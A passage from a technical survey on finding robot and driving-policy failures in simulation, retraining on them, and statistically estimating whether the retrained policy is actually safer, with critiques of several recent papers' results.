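As the policy improved, its failures shifted to later steps of the task. In a task that involves putting a sausage in a jar, the original policy never got the jar out of the cabinet in 51% of runs. After one round, this fell to 12%, but the share of runs that stalled at opening the lid rose from 24% to 40%. After two rounds, 79% of runs reached the sausage, though none completed the task. The first set of detectors identified the cause of at least 94% of the original policy's failures, but only 54% to 72% of the retrained policy's failures until the agent revised them.

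Qi and colleagues also compared different kinds of training data on a trash-pickup task, using about ten hours of new data for each. The original policy succeeded in 42.5% of 40 test runs. After training on additional ordinary successful runs, the success rate was 35%, so more data alone didn't help. It was 20% after training on corrections from a separate program for each failed run. The researchers think this is because the programs solved similar failures in different ways, which gave the policy inconsistent examples. When they used one shared program for each type of failure and varied the scenes, the success rate was 58%.

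Much of the improvement came from the policy recovering from failures. In the RoboTwin tasks, targeted failures occurred in 29% of runs before training and 19% after both rounds, as measured by a revised set of detectors, while the share of failures the policy recovered from tripled. Recovery is enough when a robot drops a can, because it can pick the can up again, but it can't undo a blow to someone's hand. Recordings that start before the failure are therefore the useful ones for preventing harm. The study took place entirely in simulation and did not score harm.

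### F4R: rebuilding a real failure and varying it

*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with failures on a real robot. A vision-language model identifies the failed step and its likely cause from video. In a separate test, its diagnosis matched human labels for 69 of 80 runs on the first attempt. The system then rebuilds the scene in a simulator from camera images. A policy trained on one exact scene could memorize it, so the system varies only the suspected cause, such as the angle of a drawer, around its observed value.

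The policy first learns to copy successful real runs, which a program has adapted to the varied scenes, along with the original demonstrations. It then trains by reinforcement learning in the same scenes, again with some original data. Yu and colleagues tested the results on four tasks with a real arm, running 20 trials per task in each setting.

| Training | Original conditions | Failure conditions |
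|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 26.25% |
| One hour of new real demonstrations | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| Simulation with broad random variation | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| F4R | 93.75% | 90% |
| F4R without original data | 85% | 86.25% |
| F4R without the copying stage | 76.25% | 32.5% |
| F4R without reinforcement learning | 90% | 83.75% |

Reinforcement learning alone barely helped in the failure conditions, because the original policy so rarely succeeded there. Copying gave it successes to build on. Leaving out the original data cut success by 8.75 points in the original conditions and 3.75 in the failure conditions, which fits the idea that this data mainly prevents forgetting. But these gaps are only seven and three trials out of 80. Local variation beat broad variation by ten trials in the failure conditions.

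Repeating the cycle helped as well. With a bowl-stacking task, the success rate went from 30% to 80%, 90% and 95% over three rounds.

F4R uses the original task reward, which has no penalty for harm. If an arm struck someone's hand, F4R could rebuild that scene and vary the hand's position, but it would train the arm only to finish its task there. F4R also can't start until a real failure has happened, which is acceptable for a dropped bowl but not for an injury. Real near misses would be a better starting point, but to find them, the diagnosis step would have to cover runs that finished the task.

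### SimEX: repairing code instead of a network

*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar cycle to a robot controlled by short programs, which a language model writes for each task. The programs use a toolbox of functions for seeing and moving. An AI coding agent maintains the toolbox and a document that lists the functions' measured limits and known failures.

In simulation, the agent tests the toolbox on tasks and variations it invents, picks one systematic weakness and repairs the code. As it works, it replays tasks it has already solved to check that the repair hasn't broken anything, which serves the same purpose as ordinary data in fine-tuning. The agent then gets five trials on the real robot, about ten minutes in total. After each trial, it adjusts the simulator until the simulation matches what happened, then tests several possible repairs there before choosing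 one for the next trial.

The finished toolboxes succeeded in 26 of 30 real-robot trials of stowing plates, folding a towel and scanning barcodes, compared with 3 for the best alternative method. In barcode tests that replaced the real robot with a second simulator, the full method succeeded 85% of the time. The success rate fell to 58% without simulated tests of the repairs and to 24% without the initial probing.

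Repairing code has a safety advantage that the study did not examine. An engineer can add a speed limit near people to the toolbox and check that it is still there after each repair, which is impossible with a neural network's weights. The agent writes its own success conditions, so it could also test for harm, but the reported results measure only whether it finished the tasks.

### Training with a separate score for harm

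Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, also begin by provoking unsafe behaviour. According to the *SafeVLA* project page, their simulated homes include corners, blind spots, collections of fragile objects and dangerous equipment. To get the highest task return R while keeping the safety cost C within a budget, training maximizes

E[R − λC]

and adjusts λ, the price of harm, as it goes. If the average cost is above the budget, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls. Engineers therefore don't have to guess how many dishes a collision is worth. They decide how much harm to tolerate, and training finds the price that achieves it. This cut the total cost of safety violations by 83.58% compared with the previous best method, while task success rose by 3.85%.

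The budget applies to the average over all runs, so it doesn't limit the contacts in any single run. A budget of 0.1 contacts per run allows one contact in every tenth run, but also ten contacts in one run out of every hundred. *VLSA* objects that this kind of training usually treats safety as a soft goal instead of a hard constraint.

*ShieldVLA* measures safety by the worst moment ahead instead of the total cost, using a margin that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. As with the feasible region in FREA, the value of a state depends on the best possible policy. It is essentially the lowest margin still to come under that policy, so a negative value means that no policy can stay safe from there. A network estimates this value for the policy's current action. If the estimate is comfortably positive, training optimizes only the task reward, and otherwise it optimizes only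 the safety of the action. The arm can therefore work close to a hand without a penalty as long as it can still stop.

The margin comes from a vision-language model, which rates each camera image on questions such as how near the closest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading toward it. A simple formula calibrates these ratings against one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. Engineers therefore don't have to label every moment, but any danger the ratings miss will also be missing from the training signal. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead predicts future safety costs with a video world model, a network that generates what the camera would see after each action.

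Even with a harm score, the robot may be careful about the wrong things. *Act on What You See* reports that pretrained navigation policies already distinguish people from objects internally, and even register signs of coming collisions, but imitation learning fails to turn this into suitable actions. Its remedy includes training on pairs of scenes that differ in whether a person or an object is present. For a failure found at the table, engineers could add a copy of the layout with a cup in place of the hand, so that the arm could learn to wait for hands but not for cups.

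*SafeLoop* (2026) leaves the policy's weights unchanged and adds a program that intervenes during the run, as the guard in *RedVLA* does. Over 24 simulated tasks with one VLA model, the share of runs with a hazard involving the robot's body fell from 22.9% to 5.7%. Task success only went from 67.7% to 68.2%, so the success rate alone would not have shown how much safer the runs became. In a separate comparison, *SafeLoop* had higher success and fewer hazards than a reinforcement-learning baseline.

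## Overfitting to the failures that were found

After fine-tuning, a policy may handle every failure the search found and still be almost as dangerous as before. This can happen in four ways, each of which needs its own test.

| Problem | Example at the table | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing particular scenarios | The arm avoids a hand 12 cm from the glass but hits one at 15 cm | Slightly altered versions of the found failures |
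| Adapting to one generator's style of attack | The arm avoids hands that reach in a straight line but hits one that hesitates | Scenarios from a different generator |
| Forgetting ordinary situations | The arm drops glasses when nobody is at the table | Ordinary runs |
| Moving the failure elsewhere | The gripper stays clear of the hand but the elbow hits it | A new search on the retrained policy |

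Memorizing is the easiest of the four problems to prevent, because the simulator can change each scenario slightly every time the policy trains on it. *F4R* varies the suspected cause of each failure in this way. The other three problems can remain even if the policy never trains on exactly the same scenario twice.

### When a repair moves the failure

Suppose the table-clearing arm fails in 1% of its runs, in three different ways. The search finds only the most common type of failure, and engineers retrain the policy on it.

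| Kind of failure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper hits the hand | 0.5% | 0% |
| Elbow hits the hand | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Arm knocks a glass off the table | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Any failure | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Success on the found failures rises from 0% to 100%, but failures in 10,000 ordinary runs fall only from 100 to 90. The arm now avoids the hand by taking a wide path over the other glasses. This may still be an improvement, since a broken glass is usually less serious than an injured hand. But the wide path could just as easily have caused more elbow collisions, and success on the found failures would still have been 100%.

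Liu's "seesaw" problem in automated cars is the same effect. It also appears in an experiment in *MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a VLA model to drive a simulated car. The model chooses among seven speed commands and six steering commands, and a second copy of its language model turns the choice into a path. Reinforcement learning changed only how the model chooses commands. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for an offence, which also ended the run.

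When only collisions counted as offences, the car completed 50.7% of the test routes. Adding a penalty for running red lights raised this to 51.5%, but the results for particular skills changed much more. Success on emergency-braking routes rose from 60% to 69%, while success on overtaking routes fell from 71% to 58%. The overtaking result recovered after the team added penalties for leaving the route and ignoring stop signs. The drop was about six routes, so chance may explain part of it, but even a real drop would not have been visible in the overall success rate.

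### Policies tested on other generators' attacks

Testing a policy only on attacks from the generator used to train it can make it look safer than it is. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* tested four driving policies on attacks from three generators: SAGE (the paper's own method), CAT, and a set of hand-written rules. The table gives the collision rates.

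| Training scenes | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Hand-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| SAGE | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Hand-written rules | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

Each adversarially trained policy had the lowest collision rate on attacks from its own generator, but it led the second-best policy by only 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points, which is within the variation between training runs. The contrast between the CAT policy and the policy trained on hand-written rules is harder to explain by that variation. The CAT policy's collision rate was 5 points lower on CAT's attacks but almost 10 points higher on the hand-written ones.

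Compared with training on recorded traffic, training with CAT reduced collisions by 34% on its own attacks but by only 16% on the other two kinds. Training with the hand-written rules reduced them by 36% and 24%, respectively. The rule-trained policy drives slowly, which probably helps against any attacker. Training with SAGE reduced collisions by about 30% both on its own attacks and on the others.

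SAGE may generalize better because its attacks vary more in strength. The researchers tuned one copy of a traffic model to attack and another to drive realistically, then averaged the two networks' parameters:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)·θ_real + λ·θ_adv

Raising λ from 0 to 1 makes the traffic gradually more aggressive. During training, both λ and the share of scenes with an attack increased, while the other scenes stayed ordinary. The paper credits this schedule with preventing overfitting, but the comparison can't separate the schedule's effect from the generator's.

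### ADV-0: an adversary that follows the policy

A later study by an overlapping team, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), introduced ADV-0. Its adversary tries to lower the policy's total return, including progress and comfort, instead of only causing collisions, so it can also find situations where the car leaves its path or stalls at a junction.

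The ideal adversary chooses a path y for another vehicle with probability

P*(y) = P(y) · e^(−J(y)/τ) / Z

P(y) is the path's probability in ordinary traffic according to a pretrained model, J(y) is the policy's return when the other vehicle takes that path, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature τ sets how strongly the adversary favours harmful paths. For example, suppose that in ordinary traffic the other vehicle stays in its lane with probability 0.99 and cuts in with probability 0.01, and that the policy's return is 10 if the vehicle stays and 5 if it cuts in. The adversary then cuts in about 3% of the time with τ = 5, 60% of the time with τ = 1, and almost always with τ = 0.5.

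The program can't compute this distribution over all possible paths, so the traffic model generates a limited number. Like CAT, the program estimates the policy's return for each path by comparing it with the policy's recent runs in the same scene, instead of running a simulation. It then draws a path at random, with a higher chance for those with lower estimated returns.

As the policy improves, the manoeuvres that still defeat it become rarer in the original traffic model, so ADV-0 keeps updating that model. It takes pairs of clearly different paths and makes the one with the lower estimated return for the current policy more probable, using the same preference method as AlignADV. A penalty for moving far from the original model keeps the traffic plausible. With updating, 25% of the attacks were rare types of manoeuvre, compared with 14% without it.

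The team trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms and five random starts for each. The table gives their average crash rates in five test environments.

| Test scenes | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained on hand-written attacks | Trained with CAT | ADV-0 without updating | ADV-0 with updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 20.1% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
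| Hand-written attacks | 31.0% | 27.9% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 21.7% |
| CAT attacks | 36.8% | 31.1% | 31.3% | 29.9% | 27.1% |
| SAGE attacks | 33.9% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| ADV-0 attacks | 37.4% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 31.7% | 28.9% |
| Average | 32.0% | 28.7% | 27.9% | 25.8% | 24.0% |

The full method had the lowest crash rate in every environment, including those built by competing methods. Its policies also completed more of each route, 71% on average compared with 68% for CAT, so they did not avoid crashes by driving less.

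The paper's results do not support its claim that rival methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against others. On CAT's attacks, policies trained with CAT crashed slightly more often than policies trained on hand-written attacks. On the hand-written attacks, the CAT policies did better. Compared with training on recorded traffic, training with CAT reduced crashes by 15% on CAT's attacks and by 12% on the other generated attacks. Training on hand-written attacks reduced crashes by 10% on those attacks and by 12% on the others.

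This is very different from the SAGE study, where CAT's advantage roughly halved on unfamiliar attacks. Both studies used the same simulator and traffic recordings from Waymo. ADV-0's averages cover 30 training runs per method, so they should be less affected by chance. Adapting to a generator's style is still a risk, but its size seems to depend on training details that neither study isolates.

Updating the adversary lowered the average crash rate by 1.8 points. The improvement appeared in all five environments and is probably not due to chance, but updating also increased training time from 4.5 to 5.9 hours. A fairer comparison would train the version without updates for 5.9 hours as well.

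The adversary's objective mattered at least as much. The policies' average crash rate was 27.0% when the team updated the adversary using collisions alone, and 24.0% when they used the estimated return, which accounts for more than crashes.

### What the bound on real-world return assumes

The ADV-0 paper also proves a lower bound on the policy's return in real traffic:

J_real ≥ J_adv − [√2 · γ · V_max / (1 − γ)] · √D

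J_adv is the policy's return against the adversary, γ is the factor that discounts later rewards, and V_max is the highest possible return. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's traffic and the ordinary-traffic model.

The proof starts from the fact that a small change in traffic changes the expected value of the next state only slightly. It bounds this change at each step using the difference between the two traffic distributions, adds up the bounds over time, and uses a standard inequality to express the total in terms of D. So if the two kinds of traffic are similar enough, the policy's return in ordinary traffic can't be far below its return against the adversary.

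For realistic attacks, however, the guarantee is extremely weak. Suppose each step's reward lies between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, a common choice. V_max is then 100, and the number in square brackets is about 14,000. If D is only 0.01, the bound subtracts 1,400 from the return. A policy with a perfect score of 100 against the adversary would then have a guaranteed return of at least −1,300 in real traffic, which is far below the lowest possible return of −100.

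The bound is useful in this example only if D is below about 0.0002. The adversary's choices could then differ from ordinary traffic only about 1% of the time, which leaves it little room to attack. The paper proves a similar bound on the cost of collisions and calls it a safety certificate, but that bound has the same weakness.

The proof also assumes that the pretrained traffic model accurately represents real traffic. If it did, engineers could measure the policy's return by running it in the model and wouldn't need a bound. Otherwise, the bound needs another term for the difference between the model and reality, which could be large for the rare events that matter most. The bound gives a reason to keep the adversary close to plausible traffic, but it can't show that a policy is safe.

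### Forgetting, or learning to hold back

Training for longer on difficult runs can make a policy worse than it was at the start. Fu and colleagues trained their driving model on 44 routes, with five runs per route in each round. After every round, they tested it on a benchmark of 220 routes.

| Rounds of training | Routes completed | Overtaking | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.30% | 66.67% | 60.00% |
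| 1 | 48.61% | 64.44% | 60.00% |
| 2 | 55.09% | 75.56% | 68.33% |
| 3 | 53.24% | 64.44% | 66.67% |
| 4 | 46.30% | 53.33% | 61.67% |
| 5 | 45.12% | 48.89% | 61.07% |

The paper attributes the fall from 55.09% to 45.12% to forgetting, because the later updates rely on a narrow set of recent runs. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to hold back. After five rounds, emergency braking was still slightly better than before training, while overtaking was much worse. Under the model's reward, a car that stops and waits scores zero, which is better on average than attempting a manoeuvre with less than an even chance of success. Counting how many of the lost overtaking routes ended in a crash and how many ended with the car waiting would help separate the two explanations.

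Stopping after two rounds avoided the loss, but the team chose that point using the same benchmark on which it reports the result. The benchmark also seems to include the 44 training routes. After two rounds, the number of successes on those routes rose from 13 to 17, and the success rate on the remaining routes rose from 54.7% to 59.4%. The gain on the remaining routes is better evidence that the training helped beyond the routes it used. Stopping at the first sign of decline would have ended training after one round and missed the improvement. Early stopping therefore needs a separate set of test scenarios and should allow for a temporary decline.

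Keeping the new policy close to the old one also helped. The team added a penalty for changing the probabilities of the model's driving commands too much. The model completed 55.09% of the routes with the penalty and 46.73% without it, and the lower figure is worse than before training. The evidence for the penalty is stronger than the evidence for early stopping, because this comparison changes only how the team constrained the updates. But the penalty can also make the model slower to learn caution if the old policy was confidently wrong near people.

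### How much ordinary data to mix in

The usual protection against forgetting is to mix in ordinary examples. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, measured how the mixture affects a text classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

A language model wrote new sentences, and the program kept those that the classifier got wrong but three other language models labelled as intended. It grouped these failures by similarity. A second learning algorithm then chose which groups to train on, with the reward

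G = gain on hard examples − β_f · loss on ordinary examples − β_c · share of the data budget used

The constants β_f and β_c set how much forgetting and data use count against a choice. The penalty for forgetting directly discourages repairs that damage ordinary performance.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy on three test sets. SNLI contains the kind of examples the classifier originally learned from, ANLI contains examples people wrote to fool classifiers, and MultiNLI covers other kinds of text.

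| Training data | SNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 88.48% | 75.04% | 54.67% |
| Found failures only | 90.54% | 79.12% | 69.21% |
| One original example per failure | 90.78% | 80.43% | 69.37% |
| One per two failures | 92.33% | 80.67% | 70.59% |
| One per three failures | 92.41% | 80.89% | 69.81% |
| One per four failures | 92.60% | 80.95% | 71.99% |

Accuracy on ordinary examples rose even without mixing in original examples, which Kazoom and colleagues present as protection against forgetting. The generated sentences probably resembled the original data closely enough to also serve as ordinary training examples. Mixing improved the results further, by about two points on SNLI at the best ratio.

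The best ratio of failures to original data is uncertain. By the paper's definition, the share of original data in these mixtures rises from 0% to 50% and then falls to 20%, yet accuracy on SNLI rises throughout. If the ratio ran the other way, with up to four original examples per failure, accuracy would rise with the share of original data. The definition also calls for the whole original training set, about 550,000 examples for SNLI, plus up to four times as many failures, but each method of generating failures left only about 6,000 validated ones.

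Robot studies give more relevant evidence. *F4R* did worse in ordinary conditions when trained without its original data. The share of ordinary data that worked well ranged from half in Qi and colleagues' study to eight ninths in *VILTA*. Mixing in ordinary data therefore seems worthwhile, but finding the right share requires testing the particular robot.

Mixing ordinary runs into the training data preserves only the skills those runs exercise. If they all take place at an empty table, the arm may still handle glasses well but forget how to work normally beside a person sitting still.

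### Varied failures and held-out kinds

The best evidence for training on varied failures is still the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. One VLA model finished fewer tasks after training on a narrow cluster of failures and more after training on varied ones. The experiment did not measure harm.

ADV-0's temperature results give weaker support for the same idea. Always choosing the worst attack led to poorer policies than sometimes choosing milder ones, but so did a temperature high enough to make the choice nearly random. Always choosing the worst attack also makes training harder, so the result can't show how much variety contributed. The text-classifier study also groups its failures by kind, but its main results compare validated with unvalidated examples, so they don't show whether choosing among the groups worked better than drawing failures at random.

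Engineers can test whether variety in training has led to a general skill by holding out a whole kind of failure. Suppose the search found 40 layouts in which the arm hits a hand, 32 with the gripper and 8 with the elbow. If the engineers hold out ten layouts at random, about eight will be gripper collisions much like those in training, and success on them would rule out little more than memorization of individual layouts. If they instead hold out all the elbow collisions and train on the rest, success on the elbow collisions would suggest that the arm has learned to keep its whole body away from hands.

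ADV-0 includes a related test in which the policies faced dangerous moments from recorded traffic, such as a time to collision below 0.4 seconds or a very unusual path, without any generated attack. When the surrounding traffic reacted to the car, the near-miss rate was 63% for ADV-0, 74% for training on hand-written attacks, 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recorded traffic.

This is good evidence that adversarial training can help with dangers that no generator produced. The ranking also differs from the one in the five test environments, where CAT had a slightly lower average crash rate than the hand-written attacks. This test does not count collisions as near misses, so the near-miss rate could also fall because some near misses became crashes. The average shortest time to collision is evidence against that, since it was longer for ADV-0 (0.99 seconds) than for training on recorded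 traffic (0.59 seconds). The scenes still came from the same collection of recordings as the training traffic, so they do not test the policies in a new city or on a different kind of road.

A held-out kind of failure stops being a fair test once engineers use it to choose between policies, because they will tend to pick one that happens to do well on it. They need a second held-out kind for the final test. Holding back failures also deprives the robot of practice on dangers its engineers already know about. They can add those failures to the training set after the test, but people will then work beside a retrained robot rather than the one that passed.

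## Measuring whether the retrained robot is safer

In the earlier example, the retrained arm avoided every collision the search had found, but its overall failure rate fell only from 1.0% to 0.9%. Success on found failures is a poor measure of safety because those scenarios reflect the old policy's mistakes, and the new policy has trained on them. For a sound test, engineers freeze the new policy and use scenarios that played no part in its training:

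1. They search for failures again, with at least as many runs as before and preferably with a different generator too.
2. They run the policy on kinds of hazard they held back from training, such as all elbow collisions.
3. They run it in ordinary scenarios to check that it still does its job.
4. They estimate its overall failure rate under the nominal distribution, using importance weights if failures are rare.

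The first two steps reveal weaknesses, but only the last estimates how often the robot would hurt someone. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of runs.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

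p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Even 3,000 clean trials show only, at the same confidence level, that the rate is below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, an arm that clears the table after three meals a day could still hit someone about once a year.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) extends the bound to tests that include failures. The bound is the highest failure rate that would still leave at least a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. For 3,000 runs, it is 0.10% with no failures, 0.16% with one and 0.21% with two.

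Engineers have to fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping when the results look good makes the bound too low. The runs must also be independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated industrial robots do several jobs without a reset, warns that each job depends on the state the earlier ones left behind. If an arm clears ten tables in a row without a reset, 300 such sequences count as 300 observations instead of 3,000. If no sequence contains a failure, the bound is 1% per sequence.

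Choosing among several policies also weakens the bound. Suppose engineers train 20 policies that all fail in 0.1% of runs. Each has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Vincent and colleagues correct for this by requiring a higher confidence level for each policy. With 20 candidates, each needs almost 6,000 failure-free runs for the same 0.1% bound.

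### Comparing the old policy with the new one

Showing that retraining helped usually takes far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, engineers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each policy. Telling 1.0% from 0.9% takes about 150,000 runs per policy, which at half a minute each would keep a real arm busy for more than seven weeks. Telling 1.0% from 0.5% takes only about 4,700.

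Running both policies in the same scenarios can reduce the number of scenarios needed. McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired results, uses only the scenarios in which one policy fails and the other doesn't. In the table-clearing example, retraining fixed failures in 0.5% of scenarios and caused new ones in another 0.4%, so detecting the improvement would take about 71,000 scenarios. If it had fixed failures in 0.1% and caused none, about 8,000 would be enough. Counting fixed and new failures separately also shows when retraining has introduced new dangers, which can't be seen from the net change alone.

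Sequential tests let engineers check results as they come in and stop early without invalidating the conclusion. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), these tests saved 25–35% of 2,000 simulated runs. Graded scores can save more. Abuelsamen describes a comparison that needed 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score. For safety, the score could be the smallest gap between arm and hand, but a larger average gap doesn't guarantee fewer collisions.

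### Proposals fitted to the old policy

Importance sampling can estimate rare failure rates with far fewer simulations, but the proposal distribution has to suit the policy under test. Learning a good proposal requires many examples of failures, as Corso and colleagues note, but the examples available after retraining are failures of the old policy.

Suppose engineers draw 90% of their scenarios from a distribution fitted to the old collisions, with the hand just behind the glass, and 10% from the nominal distribution. The new policy avoids the old collisions but knocks over glasses at the far edge of the table, which happens in 0.4% of real runs and almost never in the fitted scenarios. Of 1,000 test runs, only about 100 come from the nominal distribution, so the test has a 67% chance of including none of these failures. If it includes one, that failure has a weight of about 10 and the estimate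 is 1%. The engineers would therefore report either zero or at least 1%, although the estimate is correct on average.

Without the nominal share of test runs, testers might never see the new failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) keeps such a share when testing a four-legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs.

The 3/n rule also changes when scenarios come from a proposal distribution. If a share ε of them comes from the nominal distribution, n runs without a failure bound the real failure rate at about 3/(εn). With ε = 10%, 3,000 such runs show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Engineers therefore need to search for the new policy's failures, fit a new proposal to them, and then draw fresh scenarios for the estimate.

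### Guarantees from random scenarios

The bound also assumes that the policy was final before anyone drew the test scenarios. If engineers train a policy on 3,000 scenarios until it passes all of them, running them again proves nothing about other scenarios, because a policy that had memorized those 3,000 would pass even if it often failed on others.

In August 2026, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, built a training method around this requirement:

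1. Choose a small region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably safe under a simplified model.
2. Train a neural policy on a set of scenarios from this region. The algorithm makes random changes to the network's parameters, tests them in the worst scenarios, and moves the parameters in the direction that did better.
3. Test the policy in fresh random scenarios. It fails if it breaks a safety limit or if its return falls below a stated minimum.
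4. If it fails any, add those scenarios to the training set, retrain, and restart the test from zero.
5. If it passes, enlarge the region along one axis and repeat. If no policy passes in the larger region, return to the last one that did and try another axis.

The result is a policy and a region with a guarantee. With 99% confidence, the policy breaks a safety limit or misses the minimum return in at most 1% of scenarios drawn from the region. A policy can't pass by standing still if that earns less than the minimum return.

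Each retest gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. For a single test, requiring 459 clean scenarios in a row is enough to keep the chance of passing a policy that fails 1% of the time below 1%. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), the source of the procedure, reports needing well over 1,000. The same policy would pass 1,000 scenarios with a probability of about 1 in 23,000, so its total chance of passing would stay below 1% even after 200 attempts. Only 6 of 25 published policies for simulated walking and hopping robots passed the same check when it was applied to safety alone.

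The team tested the new method on a cart balancing a pole and on a quadrotor drone. The verified region was 6 times as large as the provably safe one for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. In the original regions, policies from four reinforcement learning methods broke safety limits in 3% to 14% of cart scenarios and 5% to 48% of drone scenarios, and none passed the test.

On the real cart and drone, the team compared two verified neural policies with the linear controller, in still air and with a powerful fan blowing. The policy trained with sensor and motor noise steadied the cart in under two seconds, while the one trained without noise took 14 to 20 seconds. The noise-trained policy also had the lowest tracking error on the drone, where the linear controller failed with the fan on. Both neural policies had the same kind of guarantee, so the guarantee didn't predict the difference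 between them. These tests also can't confirm the 1% figure, since that would take about 300 failure-free trials on the real machine.

The guarantee applies only to the simulator, region and run length used in the test. The two policies from the first training stage had passed the test in the smaller region, but neither could fly the drone's course in a more detailed simulator. The test also drew starting states uniformly, so the 1% is a failure rate in real use only if real starting states are equally spread out. The experiments did not include cameras or people.

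Vincent and colleagues show how to allow for an inaccurate simulator. If the real failure rate is at most α higher than the simulated one, engineers can bound the real rate by adding α to the bound from simulation. With α = 0.5%, 3,000 simulated runs without a failure give a bound of 0.6%, and more simulated runs cannot bring it below 0.5%. Engineers need real trials to justify a smaller α.

### Cautious or merely timid

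A low failure rate can mean that the robot is careful or that it does very little, so two policies for the table-clearing arm can have the same collision rate without being equally careful.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 10 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Tasks completed | 96% | 71% |
| Time per glass with nobody near | 6 s | 11 s |
| Average speed within 20 cm of a hand | 0.10 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
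| Runs with a needless stop | 1% | 24% |
| Near misses | 40 in 10,000 | 310 in 10,000 |

Robot A works quickly when nobody is near and slows down beside a hand. Robot B is slow and often stops at an empty table, yet it moves faster than A when a hand is close. B is timid but not cautious, and it has about 35% more collisions per completed task than A. Engineers should measure speed separately with and without a person nearby, because B's lower average speed would hide this problem.

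Engineers can identify needless stops by restoring the simulator to the moment when the arm stopped and letting it continue at normal speed. The stop was needless if the arm would have stayed at least a set distance from everyone. This test is unfair when a jug may hide a hand, because stopping can be right even if no hand is there. Engineers can then repeat the test, placing a hand behind the jug as often as one would be there in reality, and count the stop as needless only if the risk of continuing was below a chosen limit.

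Near misses have to be defined by speed as well as distance, such as passing within 3 cm of a hand at more than 0.2 m/s, so that slow, careful reaches don't count. Because near misses are more common than collisions, changes in their rate are easier to detect. Detecting a drop in the near-miss rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 runs per policy, while detecting a drop in the collision rate from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000. Engineers still have to report both rates, in case near misses fell because some became collisions.

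### When the scene changes during a run

Many tests set up the scene before the robot moves and don't change it afterwards, but a person can reach across the table when the arm is already halfway to the glass. In *LIBERO-MAX* (September 2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested how 14 pretrained robot policies handle such changes. They ran each policy in 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. Both runs in a pair begin with the same actions, but in one the scene changes as the gripper approaches an object. For example, the target may move, the camera may shift, or an obstacle may appear.

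The changes reduced success by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. Each policy failed between 20.8% and 56.1% of the tasks it had completed without a change. MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate after a change, lost 1,336 of its 6,427 successes and gained 264. Moving the target reduced success the most for 11 of the 14 policies.

One possible cause is that many policies plan several actions at a time and finish them before processing a new image. After a change, six policies averaged two to seven outdated actions. When four policies received new images more or less often, the loss stayed between 11 and 23 points at every setting. Some failures also depended on when the change happened. In 84 camera tests across three policies, the policy succeeded when either view was used throughout but failed when the view changed partway through. A search that only varies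 starting conditions would miss these failures.

*LIBERO-MAX* measured task completion, not safety. An obstacle in the arm's path reduced success by only 1.8 to 8.3 points, but this doesn't show that the robots were safe. A robot that pushed the obstacle aside and finished would count as a success, and one that stopped to avoid it could count as a failure. The researchers suggest that future work account for unsafe contacts and unnecessary interruptions. The same pairs of runs could be used to measure both, since a cautious robot would slow down or stop only in the run with the obstacle.

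### Testing in a learned video simulator

Building a physics simulation of every kitchen is slow, so some developers test policies in video generated by world models instead. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) checked seven of these models against two physics simulators and a real humanoid robot to see whether policies failed in the same way, at the same step of the task and under the same conditions.

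For five policies on the two-armed RoboTwin tasks, the best world model's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's, compared with 0.94 for a rerun of the simulator. The world models' estimates of how often a policy chose the wrong action or carried out the right one badly were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for a rerun. In a block-sorting task, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the simulator's runs. In one world model, that figure was 6%, and most failures happened later, when the robot placed a block. Engineers relying on that model would have collected training data for placing blocks instead of grasping them.

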